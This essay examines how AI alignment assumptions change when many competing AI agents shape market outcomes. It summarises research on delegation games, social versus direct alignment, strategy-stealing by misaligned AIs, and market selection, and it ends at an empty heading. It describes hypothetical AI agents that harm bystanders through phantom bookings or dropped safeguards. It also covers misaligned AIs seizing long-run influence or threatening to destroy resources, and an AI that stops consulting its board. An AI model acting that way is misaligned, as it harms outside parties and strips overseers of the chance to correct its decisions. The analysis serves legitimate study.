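# How the assumptions of AI alignment research change if outcomes emerge from markets rather than from a single agent

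## What does it mean for outcomes to come from a market, and is AI developing that way?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Most of its methods deal with one system at a time. Researchers train, test and correct a model, and assume that its behaviour determines whether things go well. But companies sell AI systems to millions of customers whose interests conflict, and the systems increasingly interact with one another. The outcome then depends on those interactions and on which systems customers keep paying for.

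*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example, set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems work for different diners. Each learns to make reservations that nobody will use, because spare bookings raise its users' chances of a confirmed seat. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people are unable to dine, although every system met its objective.

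Each of these systems is an agent, meaning that it chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its principal is the person or organisation it should act for, here a diner or a restaurant. A system is aligned, in the narrow sense most of the research uses, if it pursues what its principal wants. This is hard to achieve, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares it to writing an employment contract, which can never list every situation the employee will meet. A training reward can't cover every situation either. In the restaurant case, however, the systems are aligned in this sense, and the harm has another cause.

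Suppose an assistant reserves two tables for each party and uses only one. One assistant doing this for one party leaves one table empty, but if every assistant does it, half of all reserved tables stand empty. The lost table is an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction that no price reflects. When every assistant does this, the situation is also an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing its behaviour alone. An assistant that stopped making extra reservations would leave its own diner worse off and the city's restaurants about as empty as before. If diners switch to whichever assistant finds them tables, it would also lose its users. This is market selection, in which firms, products or AI systems that earn more survive and spread while others disappear.

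### One AI or many

The idea that a single AI will determine outcomes owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked whether the first project to build an AI far beyond human ability would gain an irreversible lead. The standard example is an AI with the goal of making paperclips that turns everything within reach into them. If one system will be that powerful, getting its goal right is nearly the whole problem. The idea also suited the mathematics that machine-learning researchers already had, in which one learner faces one environment.

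The rival picture is about as old. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and notes that the same book by Bostrom discusses it. The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since the 2000s that advances would spread through the whole economy, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) described in detail a society of competing emulated brains. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described general AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. Hanson's emulated brains are agents with their own interests, while Drexler's services need not be agents with long-range goals, so an argument about one version of "many AIs" may fail for the other.

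The difference between one AI and many is easier to define formally. A Markov decision process, the usual model of a single learner, has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Neither $P$ nor $R$ depends on $\pi$, so changing the learner's policy doesn't change how the environment responds to a given action or how that action is rewarded.

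A Markov game has several players, each with its own actions and its own reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do. Write $a_i$ for one player's action, $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the others' policies. What player $i$ experiences as "the environment" is then

$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

While the other players keep their policies fixed, player $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process and single-agent training works. Once they change their policies in response to player $i$, the left-hand side changes even though $P$ has not. For example, last year's booking records show that a spare reservation cost nothing, but that may no longer be true if restaurants have since changed their policies in response.

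Trivedi and colleagues call AI design "solipsistic" when it ignores how other agents respond to the system. They find that standard practice treats the environment as independent of the learner's policy, expects deployment to resemble training, and models other agents only as something to predict. As a result, performance after release differs from measured performance. They also make the stronger argument that this kind of optimisation undermines itself, because the harder a system exploits a regularity in old data, the more reason others have to change the behaviour that produced it. They do not measure how fast this happens. The argument is convincing where somebody loses from the exploitation. But a translation system that exploits the regularities of grammar gives nobody a reason to change their grammar, and Trivedi and colleagues expect solipsistic methods to keep working in narrow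 domains.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a sufficiently capable AI could not simply predict how everyone will respond. No data exist about a world that already contains the system, people react to predictions about them, and the joint behaviour of so many participants is too complex to model unless one returns to the old assumption that most of them do not adapt. They add that even a correct forecast would leave the people affected with no way to contest a decision. The practical objections seem weaker than they first appear. Firms anticipate their rivals with rough models every day and do tolerably well, and researchers have long trained game-playing programs against opponents that adapt. Trivedi and colleagues' own remedy is similar, since it tests AI systems against counterparties that change their strategy.

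They also consider the objection that one well-aligned system would be safer than a poorly understood crowd of them. They reply that the single system would still enter a world of people, institutions and other algorithms, having been designed as if none of them would react. That seems right for any system that others can resist or outmanoeuvre. The reply has much less force against Bostrom's case, where the system is so far ahead that nobody's reaction matters, so its strength depends largely on whether AI development is heading towards that case.

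### Four assumptions

The single-agent picture bundles together four assumptions that can fail separately.

| Assumption | What it takes for granted | How the restaurant case departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive system | The behaviour of a single AI settles the outcome | Correcting one assistant would barely change the evening |
| One recognised principal | One party has the authority and the ability to correct the AI | Each diner can instruct one assistant; nobody has authority over them all |
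| Fixed environment | The world does not adapt to the AI after deployment | Restaurants overbook and prices rise in response |
| Designer-set objective | Training by the developer, and not later competition, determines which behaviour persists | If diners switch to the assistant that finds tables, phantom booking spreads whatever its developer wanted |

Trivedi and colleagues' critique mainly concerns two assumptions: that one system determines the outcome and that its environment is fixed. Another of their examples breaks only the second. Junior radiologists who train with AI annotations learn to read images the way the AI does, senior ones lose practice, doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from those confirmations. This could happen in a single hospital with one AI system and no competitor. Hadfield and Koh offer a better starting point for examining the assumption that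 designers set an AI's objective. They observe that the commercial training processes that give AI agents their goals are themselves subject to competition.

### The market in late 2026

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that five American developers had by far the most computing capacity at the end of 2025. The median estimates, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for the top two overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Chinese developers are competitive in capability but much smaller as businesses. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Epoch AI estimates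 that those two had a combined annualised revenue of 105 billion dollars by August 2026.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and modify, lag behind these firms' models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. In cyber capabilities, an October finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, while the UK AI Security Institute had put it at four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. On either figure, a developer that holds back a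 capability for safety reasons can expect an uncontrolled substitute within about a year.

Sales of model services have become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly the value for five equal firms, while OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The four largest suppliers still hold 81% of the market, and the 2023 US merger guidelines classify any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

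Figures for consumer chatbots are much less settled, and they can support calling the market either open or dominated. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT had lost its majority. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) put ChatGPT at about 53% of worldwide web traffic to generative AI, down from about 76% a year earlier. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses Similarweb's estimates, gave it 56.6% of October's visits to the seven largest chatbots. The analytics firm Graphite, which counted sessions in apps as well as on the web, put its share at more than 81% for September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

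Fewer firms compete further up the supply chain, and ownership of computing capacity is becoming more concentrated. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2025, and the manufacturer TSMC had roughly 70% of chipmaking, according to figures collected in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The Nvidia figure excludes Google's own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power in Broadcom's shipments of those chips doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from the big cloud companies. Firms that compete to sell models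 often rent computing capacity from each other. Anthropic rents a whole data centre from xAI, a direct competitor now part of SpaceX, for what may come to 15 billion dollars a year, as Epoch AI reported in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

All these comparisons leave out models that developers use only internally. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that performed noticeably better on many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the previous generation's. Staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many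 employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. These insider accounts contain no measurements, so it is unknown how far the internal models are ahead of released ones. Because customers never use these models, market selection cannot act on them directly, but they can shape the products that reach the market by helping to build them.

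### Will it stay that way?

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed case that there will continue to be many AI agents rather than one. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans routinely do, and argue that it may first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and an orchestrating agent divides up the work and assembles the result.

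Cost is the reason to expect such arrangements. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough, and even if frontier models became cheap, a specialised model might be cheaper still. Demand would then support many specialised agents, along with software that routes each task to the right one. The network would stay sparse if connecting agents remained expensive, but it could quickly become dense if common standards brought that cost near zero, and it might become generally capable as a whole without anyone noticing when. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards built into the markets where agents trade, since alignment methods such as training on human feedback were developed with a single powerful system in mind.

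They also based their case on the uneven skills of individual models, most of which could then handle only software tasks of under three hours. That argument is weaker now, because the best models often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The cost argument does not depend on models lacking skills, and usage data give it some support. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, and found closed and open models in use side by side. Open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes handled over 30% of the text, mostly in cheap, high-volume work, while closed models handled the valuable tasks. But OpenRouter's customers have already chosen to mix models, so they may not be typical. The study also found that price alone explains little about usage, which counts against the cost argument.

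The argument for a single winner starts from automated research. If AI systems can do AI research, the developer with the best model also has the best researchers, as many as its chips can run, and they build the next model sooner. Let $x$ be a developer's capability, and suppose the speed of progress depends only on the quality of its own AI, so that $dx/dt=f(x)$ with the same $f$ for everyone. A follower four months behind then repeats the leader's path four months later. The lag stays at four months, but if $f$ rises steeply enough, developers may gain so much capability in that time that a follower whose product was once similar to the leader's can no longer compete.

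For the calendar lag to grow as well, the leader needs something the follower lacks, such as more chips, or secrecy if followers have been catching up by learning from the leader's released models. There are signs of both. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month, though this measures spending and is weak evidence about discoveries. In what Epoch AI called a naïve illustration, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, which brings them to about 80% within five years. That would still leave two firms, and the smaller, Anthropic, is gaining on OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The assumption of one decisive system describes today's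 industry poorly, but it could fit the industry that automated research might produce.

### Copies are not competitors

Counting the AI systems in use can badly overstate how many independent participants a market has, because one model may run as millions of copies, each serving a different customer. Two copies that bargain for a buyer and a seller compete in the sense that their objectives are opposed, but they have the same weights, blind spots and developer, whose next update will change both.

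Hadfield and Koh show where this matters for prices. Suppose AI agents shop on people's behalf and sometimes misjudge what they want. Prices will still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and if the mistakes average out to zero and are independent of one another. Independence is the condition that copies put at risk. If each of $n$ buyers makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

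$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\rho=0$, a million buyers reduce the variance to a millionth of its size. With $\rho=0.5$, the variance stays above half its size however many buyers there are, so a million buyers reduce it about as much as two independent ones would.

Sharing underlying models also limits what market selection can do, because selection works only where products differ. A hundred brands of shopping assistant built on three underlying models may differ in price, interface, instructions and perhaps some extra training, but customers have only three options for whatever the assistants inherit from those models.

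## If every AI serves its own principal, is the combined outcome good?

The restaurant example shows that things could still go wrong even if developers solved alignment in the narrow sense, so that every AI system did what its principal wanted. It doesn't show how much could be lost, or whether faithful AI systems could simply agree to do better. A smaller example with numbers makes both questions easier to answer.

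### Two firms and a safeguard

Two firms sell AI payment services. Each firm's AI runs its service and wants the profit its owners want. Each AI can keep or drop a safeguard that holds unusual payments for an hour while a person checks them. The safeguard costs a firm $2 million a year, and customers dislike the wait. While both firms keep it, customers spend $24 million a year, split equally, so each firm earns $10 million after paying for the safeguard. A firm that drops it alone wins two-thirds of the market. But each firm that drops it increases fraud, which shrinks the whole market by $6 million a year.

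| Profits of A and B ($ million) | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A drops it** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

Each firm earns 2 million more by dropping the safeguard, whatever the other does, so both AIs drop it and each firm earns 6 million instead of 10 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had chosen differently. Neither AI has disobeyed or miscalculated. An AI that kept the safeguard for the good of the industry would cost its owners 2 million, and they could fairly call it misaligned.

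Fraudsters might also empty the accounts of people who use neither service, costing these bystanders $5 million for each firm that drops the safeguard. An agreement between the firms to keep it would protect the bystanders too, but only because keeping it happened to benefit the firms. If the fraud hurt only bystanders, customers would stay and the market would remain at $24 million. A firm that dropped the safeguard alone would then earn $16 million while its rival earned $6 million. If both dropped it, each would earn $12 million, compared with $10 million if both kept it. The firms would no longer have a coordination problem, because dropping the safeguard would be best for each of them and for the pair. Two AIs that cooperated perfectly for their owners would therefore both drop it, gaining the firms $4 million in total while the bystanders lost $10 million.

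A contract can help with a coordination failure, in which the parties miss an outcome they would all prefer. But an externality can remain even when the parties cooperate perfectly, because the people it harms are not part of the contract.

### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses coordination failures of this kind in general. In a delegation game, each of $n$ principals hands every decision to one AI agent, and the agents then play against each other. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between an autobahn and a beach road. Control fails if a car takes the autobahn when its passenger wanted the sea view. Cooperation fails if both cars follow their passengers' wishes, take the same road and get stuck in traffic. Either failure can come from the agents' objectives or from their level of competence, so the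 paper defines four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it captures | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | The two rank all outcomes identically |
| Individual capability (IC) | How well an agent responds to what the others do | It always plays a best response |
| Collective alignment (CA) | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | All agents have the same preferences |
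| Collective capability (CC) | How far the agents avoid the losses caused by self-interest | They reach the best joint outcome, if each is also fully capable alone |

To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues first remove the arbitrary units in which utility comes. They shift each utility function $u$ by a constant and divide it by its size $m$, which gives a normalised function $u_\nu$. With hats marking the principals, the alignment of agent $i$ is then

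$$\mathrm{IA}^i = 1-\tfrac12\,m(\hat u^i_\nu-u^i_\nu).$$

An agent's individual capability is $1-\epsilon$ if it always gets at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the way from the worst to the best outcome it could get, given how the others play. Collective alignment is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's normalised preferences and those of an imaginary agent that cares about everyone's total utility. The average gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences.

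Collective capability is defined using the agents' average utility, $w$. Let $w_\star$ be its highest possible value, $w_0$ its value in the worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ its value in the worst outcome that agents with errors of size $\epsilon$ might settle into. The agents have collective capability $\mathrm{CC}$ if they can reach an average utility of at least $w_\epsilon+\mathrm{CC}\,(w_\star-w_0)$ by any means, such as contracts, norms or conversation.

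The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare $\hat w$ can fall short of its maximum when the agents play $\sigma$:

$$\hat w_\star-\hat w(\sigma)\le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m^i(1-\mathrm{IA}^i)+r^*\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\big]+R(\sigma).$$

The sum over $i$ is the damage from misaligned agents, where $\hat m^i$ is the strength of principal $i$'s preferences and $K$ is a constant that depends on how one measures size. The square brackets contain the damage from individual mistakes, $w_0-w_\epsilon$, and the damage from failing to cooperate. The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder $R$ covers cases where the agents give the principals' interests relative weights that differ from those in the principals' own utilities.

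In the safeguard game with a shrinking market, both AIs are faithful and make no mistakes, and everyone measures outcomes in dollars, so only the cooperation term is left. The best average profit is 10 and the equilibrium gives 6, so the shortfall is at most $4(1-\mathrm{CC})$. With no ability to cooperate ($\mathrm{CC}=0$), this bound is 4, which is what each firm loses. Aligning each AI better with its owners can't reduce this loss, because the alignment term is already zero.

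Sourbut and colleagues construct a prisoner's dilemma in which perfectly aligned and perfectly rational agents lose arbitrarily close to the full range between the best and worst possible results. Giving the agents similar goals may not help. In the traveller's dilemma, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value. It pays both of them the lower claim, plus a small bonus for whoever made it and minus a small penalty for the other. Each traveller gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is the lowest claim allowed. As the number of possible claims grows, the bonus becomes trivial relative to the sums at stake and the travellers' interests become almost identical, yet they still lose nearly everything.

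Even agents that are perfect in every respect guarantee only a Pareto-optimal result, one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. This is because alignment determines how an AI ranks outcomes for its own principal, but not how much weight that principal gets relative to others. Suppose A's AI counts each dollar of A's owners' profit as ten. It still ranks every outcome as they do, so its alignment score is 1. But if both AIs maximise the sum of their utilities, they will give up nine dollars of B's profit to gain one for A.

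Alignment is still necessary, because agents that cooperate well but don't share their principals' goals will cooperate in pursuit of their own. Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with all four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. Random payoffs don't resemble a market, where one firm's new customer is often another's lost one, so the experiment is weak evidence about which measure matters most between competitors. A more useful finding for developers is that watching an agent act alone gives no indication of how well it would cooperate, because the two abilities can vary independently. A company that evaluates one model at a time could therefore establish that each model is faithful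 to its principal and still not know which outcome in the payoff table to expect.

### Aligned with whom?

The theorem leaves out the bystanders because they have no agent in the game. One could add them as a third principal, but their AI would have no move to make. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws a distinction that does cover them. An AI is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator (its principal), whatever this does to others. It is socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, which means also taking into account its externalities, the effects it has on everyone else.

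"Aligned with Whom?" gives the example of a developer who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, where it also increases political polarisation. If the developer is dismayed by this, direct alignment has failed, because the system pursued too narrow a version of the developer's goals. If the developer finds out and changes nothing, the system is directly aligned and the failure is one of social alignment. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, so no test of the model alone could distinguish the two failures.

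Social alignment needs some account of what society wants, and voting doesn't always supply one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that an AI not contradict the rankings on which people broadly agree. This standard allows plenty of competition. An AI that takes customers from a rival harms the rival without compensating it, but society accepts such harm as long as consumers benefit and the firm obeys the law. The standard also makes social alignment depend on society having noticed a problem. Limits on mass surveillance seemed unnecessary while watching people took a lot of labour, and became necessary when AI greatly reduced the labour required.

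A tax is the usual economic remedy for an externality that is not bad enough to ban, and Korinek and Balwit recommend it here. But in the safeguard game, a tax equal to the harm can fail. In the version where customers stay, each dropped safeguard costs bystanders 5. If the government taxes a firm 5 for dropping its safeguard, both firms will still drop theirs, because each gains 6 before the tax, 2 from the saved cost and 4 from revenue taken from the rival. Each firm then ends up with 7, instead of the 10 it would get if both kept their safeguards, so the tax has turned the externality into a prisoner's dilemma between the firms. A tax above 6 would solve it, as would an agreement to keep the safeguards, which the firms now have a reason to want.

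Korinek and Balwit also propose rules that bind the AI as well as its operator. A regulator may find it easier to check an algorithm for biased lending than hundreds of loan officers. A law that required every payment AI to keep the safeguard would work in both versions of the game. It would also make each AI less obedient to its owners, so better social alignment can require giving up some direct alignment.

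### Can aligned AIs copy whatever wins?

The examples so far show that competition can waste resources and harm outsiders, but not that it takes power away from people. There is a serious argument that it needn't. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers the assumption that whatever strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use a corresponding one to gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for. The name comes from game theory proofs that the second player in certain symmetric games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it.

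Christiano needs the assumption for a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose people with faithful AIs control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. The people can be divided into 99 groups that each control 1%. If every group can do whatever the misaligned AI can do, and the total to be won is fixed, then no group should expect to end up with less than that AI, and the AI should expect to keep about 1%. The people wouldn't need to defeat it or agree with one another.

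The safeguard game with a shrinking market partly supports this. Suppose A's AI is misaligned and drops the safeguard to gain resources. B gets a quarter of the profits if it keeps its own safeguard and half if it copies A. Copying preserves B's share but reduces total profits from 16 to 12, when they would have been 20 had both firms kept the safeguard. This is consistent with Christiano's assumption, which concerns who holds influence in the long run. People who keep their share can use it later to repair the damage from competition, if it is repairable.

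The assumption requires that a faithful AI be about as capable as a misaligned one that costs the same, that people start with most of the resources and use faithful AIs to manage them, and that nobody can gain by destroying resources or threatening to. Christiano lists many ways such conditions could fail. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on his post, sorts most of them into three groups.

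- **Some goals attract influence more easily than others.** Developers can more easily build an AI for a goal whose achievement is easy to check. The same holds for institutions, and simple goals are easier to coordinate around. A firm can check its profits every day, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether customers' lives are going well.
- **The total is not fixed.** An AI with little to lose can threaten to destroy what others value. Some groups may want others to have less. Small groups can also leave it to large ones to pay for public goods, such as a lower risk of extinction, and put what they save into growth.
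- **People want things besides influence.** They want to stay alive, and to hear from the rest of the world without anyone manipulating them into losing their minds. They also want to use some of their resources now.

Some of these exceptions matter more than others. Spending some resources today takes away part of people's share, which they might not miss. Threats are much more serious, because the symmetry argument fails completely once a player with 1% of the resources can endanger the other 99%.

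In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to let the AI copy it. Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind, such as making money while ensuring that the user stays in control of it, and that the AI would know as much as its rivals about which resources are useful. Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier proposals for safe AI had relied on much narrower instructions. Giving an AI more freedom to pursue strategies its user can't follow makes it more competitive, but also makes the user more dependent on its having been aligned correctly.

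Christiano added another exception in the same discussion, which is that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This exception is probably the most important one for markets, because the assumption only covers what people could do with faithful AIs, and customers may choose to use other ones.

### Would faithful AIs negotiate a way out?

If both firms in the shrinking market would rather keep the safeguard, their AIs have good reason to arrange an agreement to keep it. Faithful AIs could look for agreements that people would miss, draft them in minutes and monitor compliance constantly. On this view, alignment comes first and cooperation follows, because a faithful AI that is bad at cooperating can help its principal build one that is better at it.

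The argument is strong for simple cases. Suppose the firms meet every year and each AI follows the rule "keep the safeguard until the other firm drops it, then drop it for good". Let $\delta$ be the weight of next year's profit relative to this year's. Keeping the safeguard is worth $10/(1-\delta)$, and dropping it is worth $12+6\delta/(1-\delta)$. Keeping it is at least as good when $\delta\ge 1/3$, which most firms would satisfy. If the AIs could detect a dropped safeguard within a day, a firm would gain almost nothing by dropping it.

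AI agents may be able to cooperate without repeated play. Hadfield and Koh point to work on agents that can read each other's source code. Suppose both firms use a program that keeps the safeguard if the rival's program is identical to itself and drops it otherwise. Each firm then earns 10, and a firm that switches to any other program earns at most 6, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if the game is played only once. Two firms that rent the same model come close to having identical programs, although their instructions differ. But each would need proof that the code it reads is the code its rival runs. It is also an equilibrium for both firms to use programs that always drop the safeguard.

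Owners can also spoil negotiations by choosing their AI's preferences strategically. Suppose two owners can share $10 million if they reach a deal, and one makes its AI refuse anything less than $7 million. The other side then does best to accept $3 million. If both owners do this, there is no deal and neither gets anything. Economists have long known that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are. Hadfield and Koh note that a human negotiator's preferences are hard to choose, while an AI's may be quite flexible, and warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from bargaining. They offer this as a possibility and have no evidence of its size. It complicates the hope that faithful AIs will cooperate, because each owner here deliberately chooses an AI that does not share their preferences. Deals that do succeed may be lopsided. Hadfield and Koh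 cite bargaining experiments in which some AI agents got much better deals than others.

Agreements between sellers can also cause harm. The threat that stops two firms from dropping their safeguards can stop them from cutting their prices just as well, and pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high this way. Competition law therefore restricts what rivals may agree on, including some agreements that would help everyone. If dropping a safeguard harms only bystanders and drives no customers away, better negotiation between the firms would make them more certain to drop it.

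Bystanders could have AI negotiators of their own. They lose 10 when both firms drop the safeguard, and the firms gain only 4, so everyone would be better off if the bystanders paid the firms between 4 and 10 to keep it. AI could make it easy to find a million affected people and draw up the contract. But each person would still have a reason to let the others pay, and once firms learn that bystanders pay to avoid harm, they can make money by threatening it. A law against dropping the safeguard avoids both problems, but somebody has to pass and enforce it.

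The case for negotiation is strongest when the danger is extreme and few parties matter. If honest AI advisers told the governments of the leading powers that an unrestrained race would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves, those governments would have the motive and the means to stop it. This requires advisers that forecast such dangers well, and leaders who don't mistake an AI's skill in other fields for skill at avoiding conflict. The leaders must also still be consulted. If a company board tells its AI to stop checking in because rivals move faster without such meetings, the AI will faithfully comply and no longer bring the board decisions it would have wanted to reconsider. The advisers must also exist before the race they are supposed to stop. Developers who are deciding how long to test a model while a competitor prepares its own release must reach agreements without such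 advisers.

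## What do competitive markets select for?

Even when rivals reach no agreement, the mix of behaviour in a market changes as some firms grow and others close. Economists first studied this process to settle an argument about the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Managers rarely know enough to do so, but the textbook predictions could still hold if most surviving firms happened to behave profitably.

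### Success without intention

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though no traveller planned their route. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller changes route.

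The same thing happens when wages rise. Suppose every employer in a survey says it has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour even if no individual firm has responded.

Alchian cautioned that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, and only has to do better than its actual competitors. Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. In an example Alchian takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing through luck alone.

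Milton Friedman made a stronger claim than Alchian's in 1953. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes his argument that businesses prosper and expand when their behaviour is consistent with maximising returns and otherwise lose resources, so natural selection helps to justify the textbook assumption that firms maximise returns. Unlike Alchian's version, which allows for a market full of mediocre firms, Friedman's requires some firm to have already found the best behaviour, because selection can't spread behaviour that no firm has tried.

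The economist Sidney Winter objected in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) that Friedman's argument lacked a mechanism and treated habit and chance as interchangeable causes of a firm's behaviour. There is no particular reason to expect a firm that chose well by chance this year to choose well next year, so giving it more resources doesn't make good choices more common. Selection works only if behaviour persists and profitable firms expand, and their owners may prefer to take the profits out.

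Maximising profit may even require taking the money out of the firm. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm that maximises the expected value of its owners' dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that hold more money back have some chance of surviving indefinitely, so nearly all the survivors are eventually firms that did not maximise profit.

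### Routines, search and selection

*An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) supplied a mechanism. Its basic unit is the routine, a firm's regular way of doing something, such as how a bank checks loan applications. Staff know much of a routine without being able to write it down, so it persists and is hard for rivals to copy exactly. In a simple version of the model, firm $i$ has capital $K_i$ and a technique with productivity $A_i$, and each period runs as follows.

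1. Every firm produces what its current technique allows, $q_i=A_iK_i$.
2. Total output determines the price $P$, which falls as output rises.
3. Each firm earns a profit of $\pi_i=PA_i-c$ per unit of capital, where $c$ is the cost of running that capital, including research.
4. Firms search for better techniques by imitating rivals or doing their own research. Success is random but more likely for firms that spend more, and a firm adopts what it finds only if it raises productivity.
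5. Profitable firms invest and grow, while firms that lose money shrink.

The next period starts from the new amounts of capital and new techniques. Nobody has to find the best possible technique at any stage.

Suppose $c=1$ and two firms have productivities of 1.2 and 1.05. At a price of 1 they earn returns of 20% and 5%, so both expand. If the extra output pushes the price down to 0.9, the first firm still earns 8%, but the second loses 5.5% and starts to shrink. The second firm's productivity has not changed, and it would have survived if its rival had not grown.

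This dependence on rivals complicates Friedman's argument. Nelson and Winter recognised that the most profitable rule may change with market conditions. In a 2002 model, Blume and Easley let prices respond as firms reinvested their earnings and found that only profit maximisers persist in any steady state. But they add that the market may never reach one, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the meantime.

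*Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (Foss, 2006) argues that the theory needs slow adjustment but not routines, since political deadlock inside a firm or its managers' biases could slow adjustment just as well. This makes the theory easier to apply outside the firms it was written for, because it requires only differences that last long enough to affect growth.

### The Price equation

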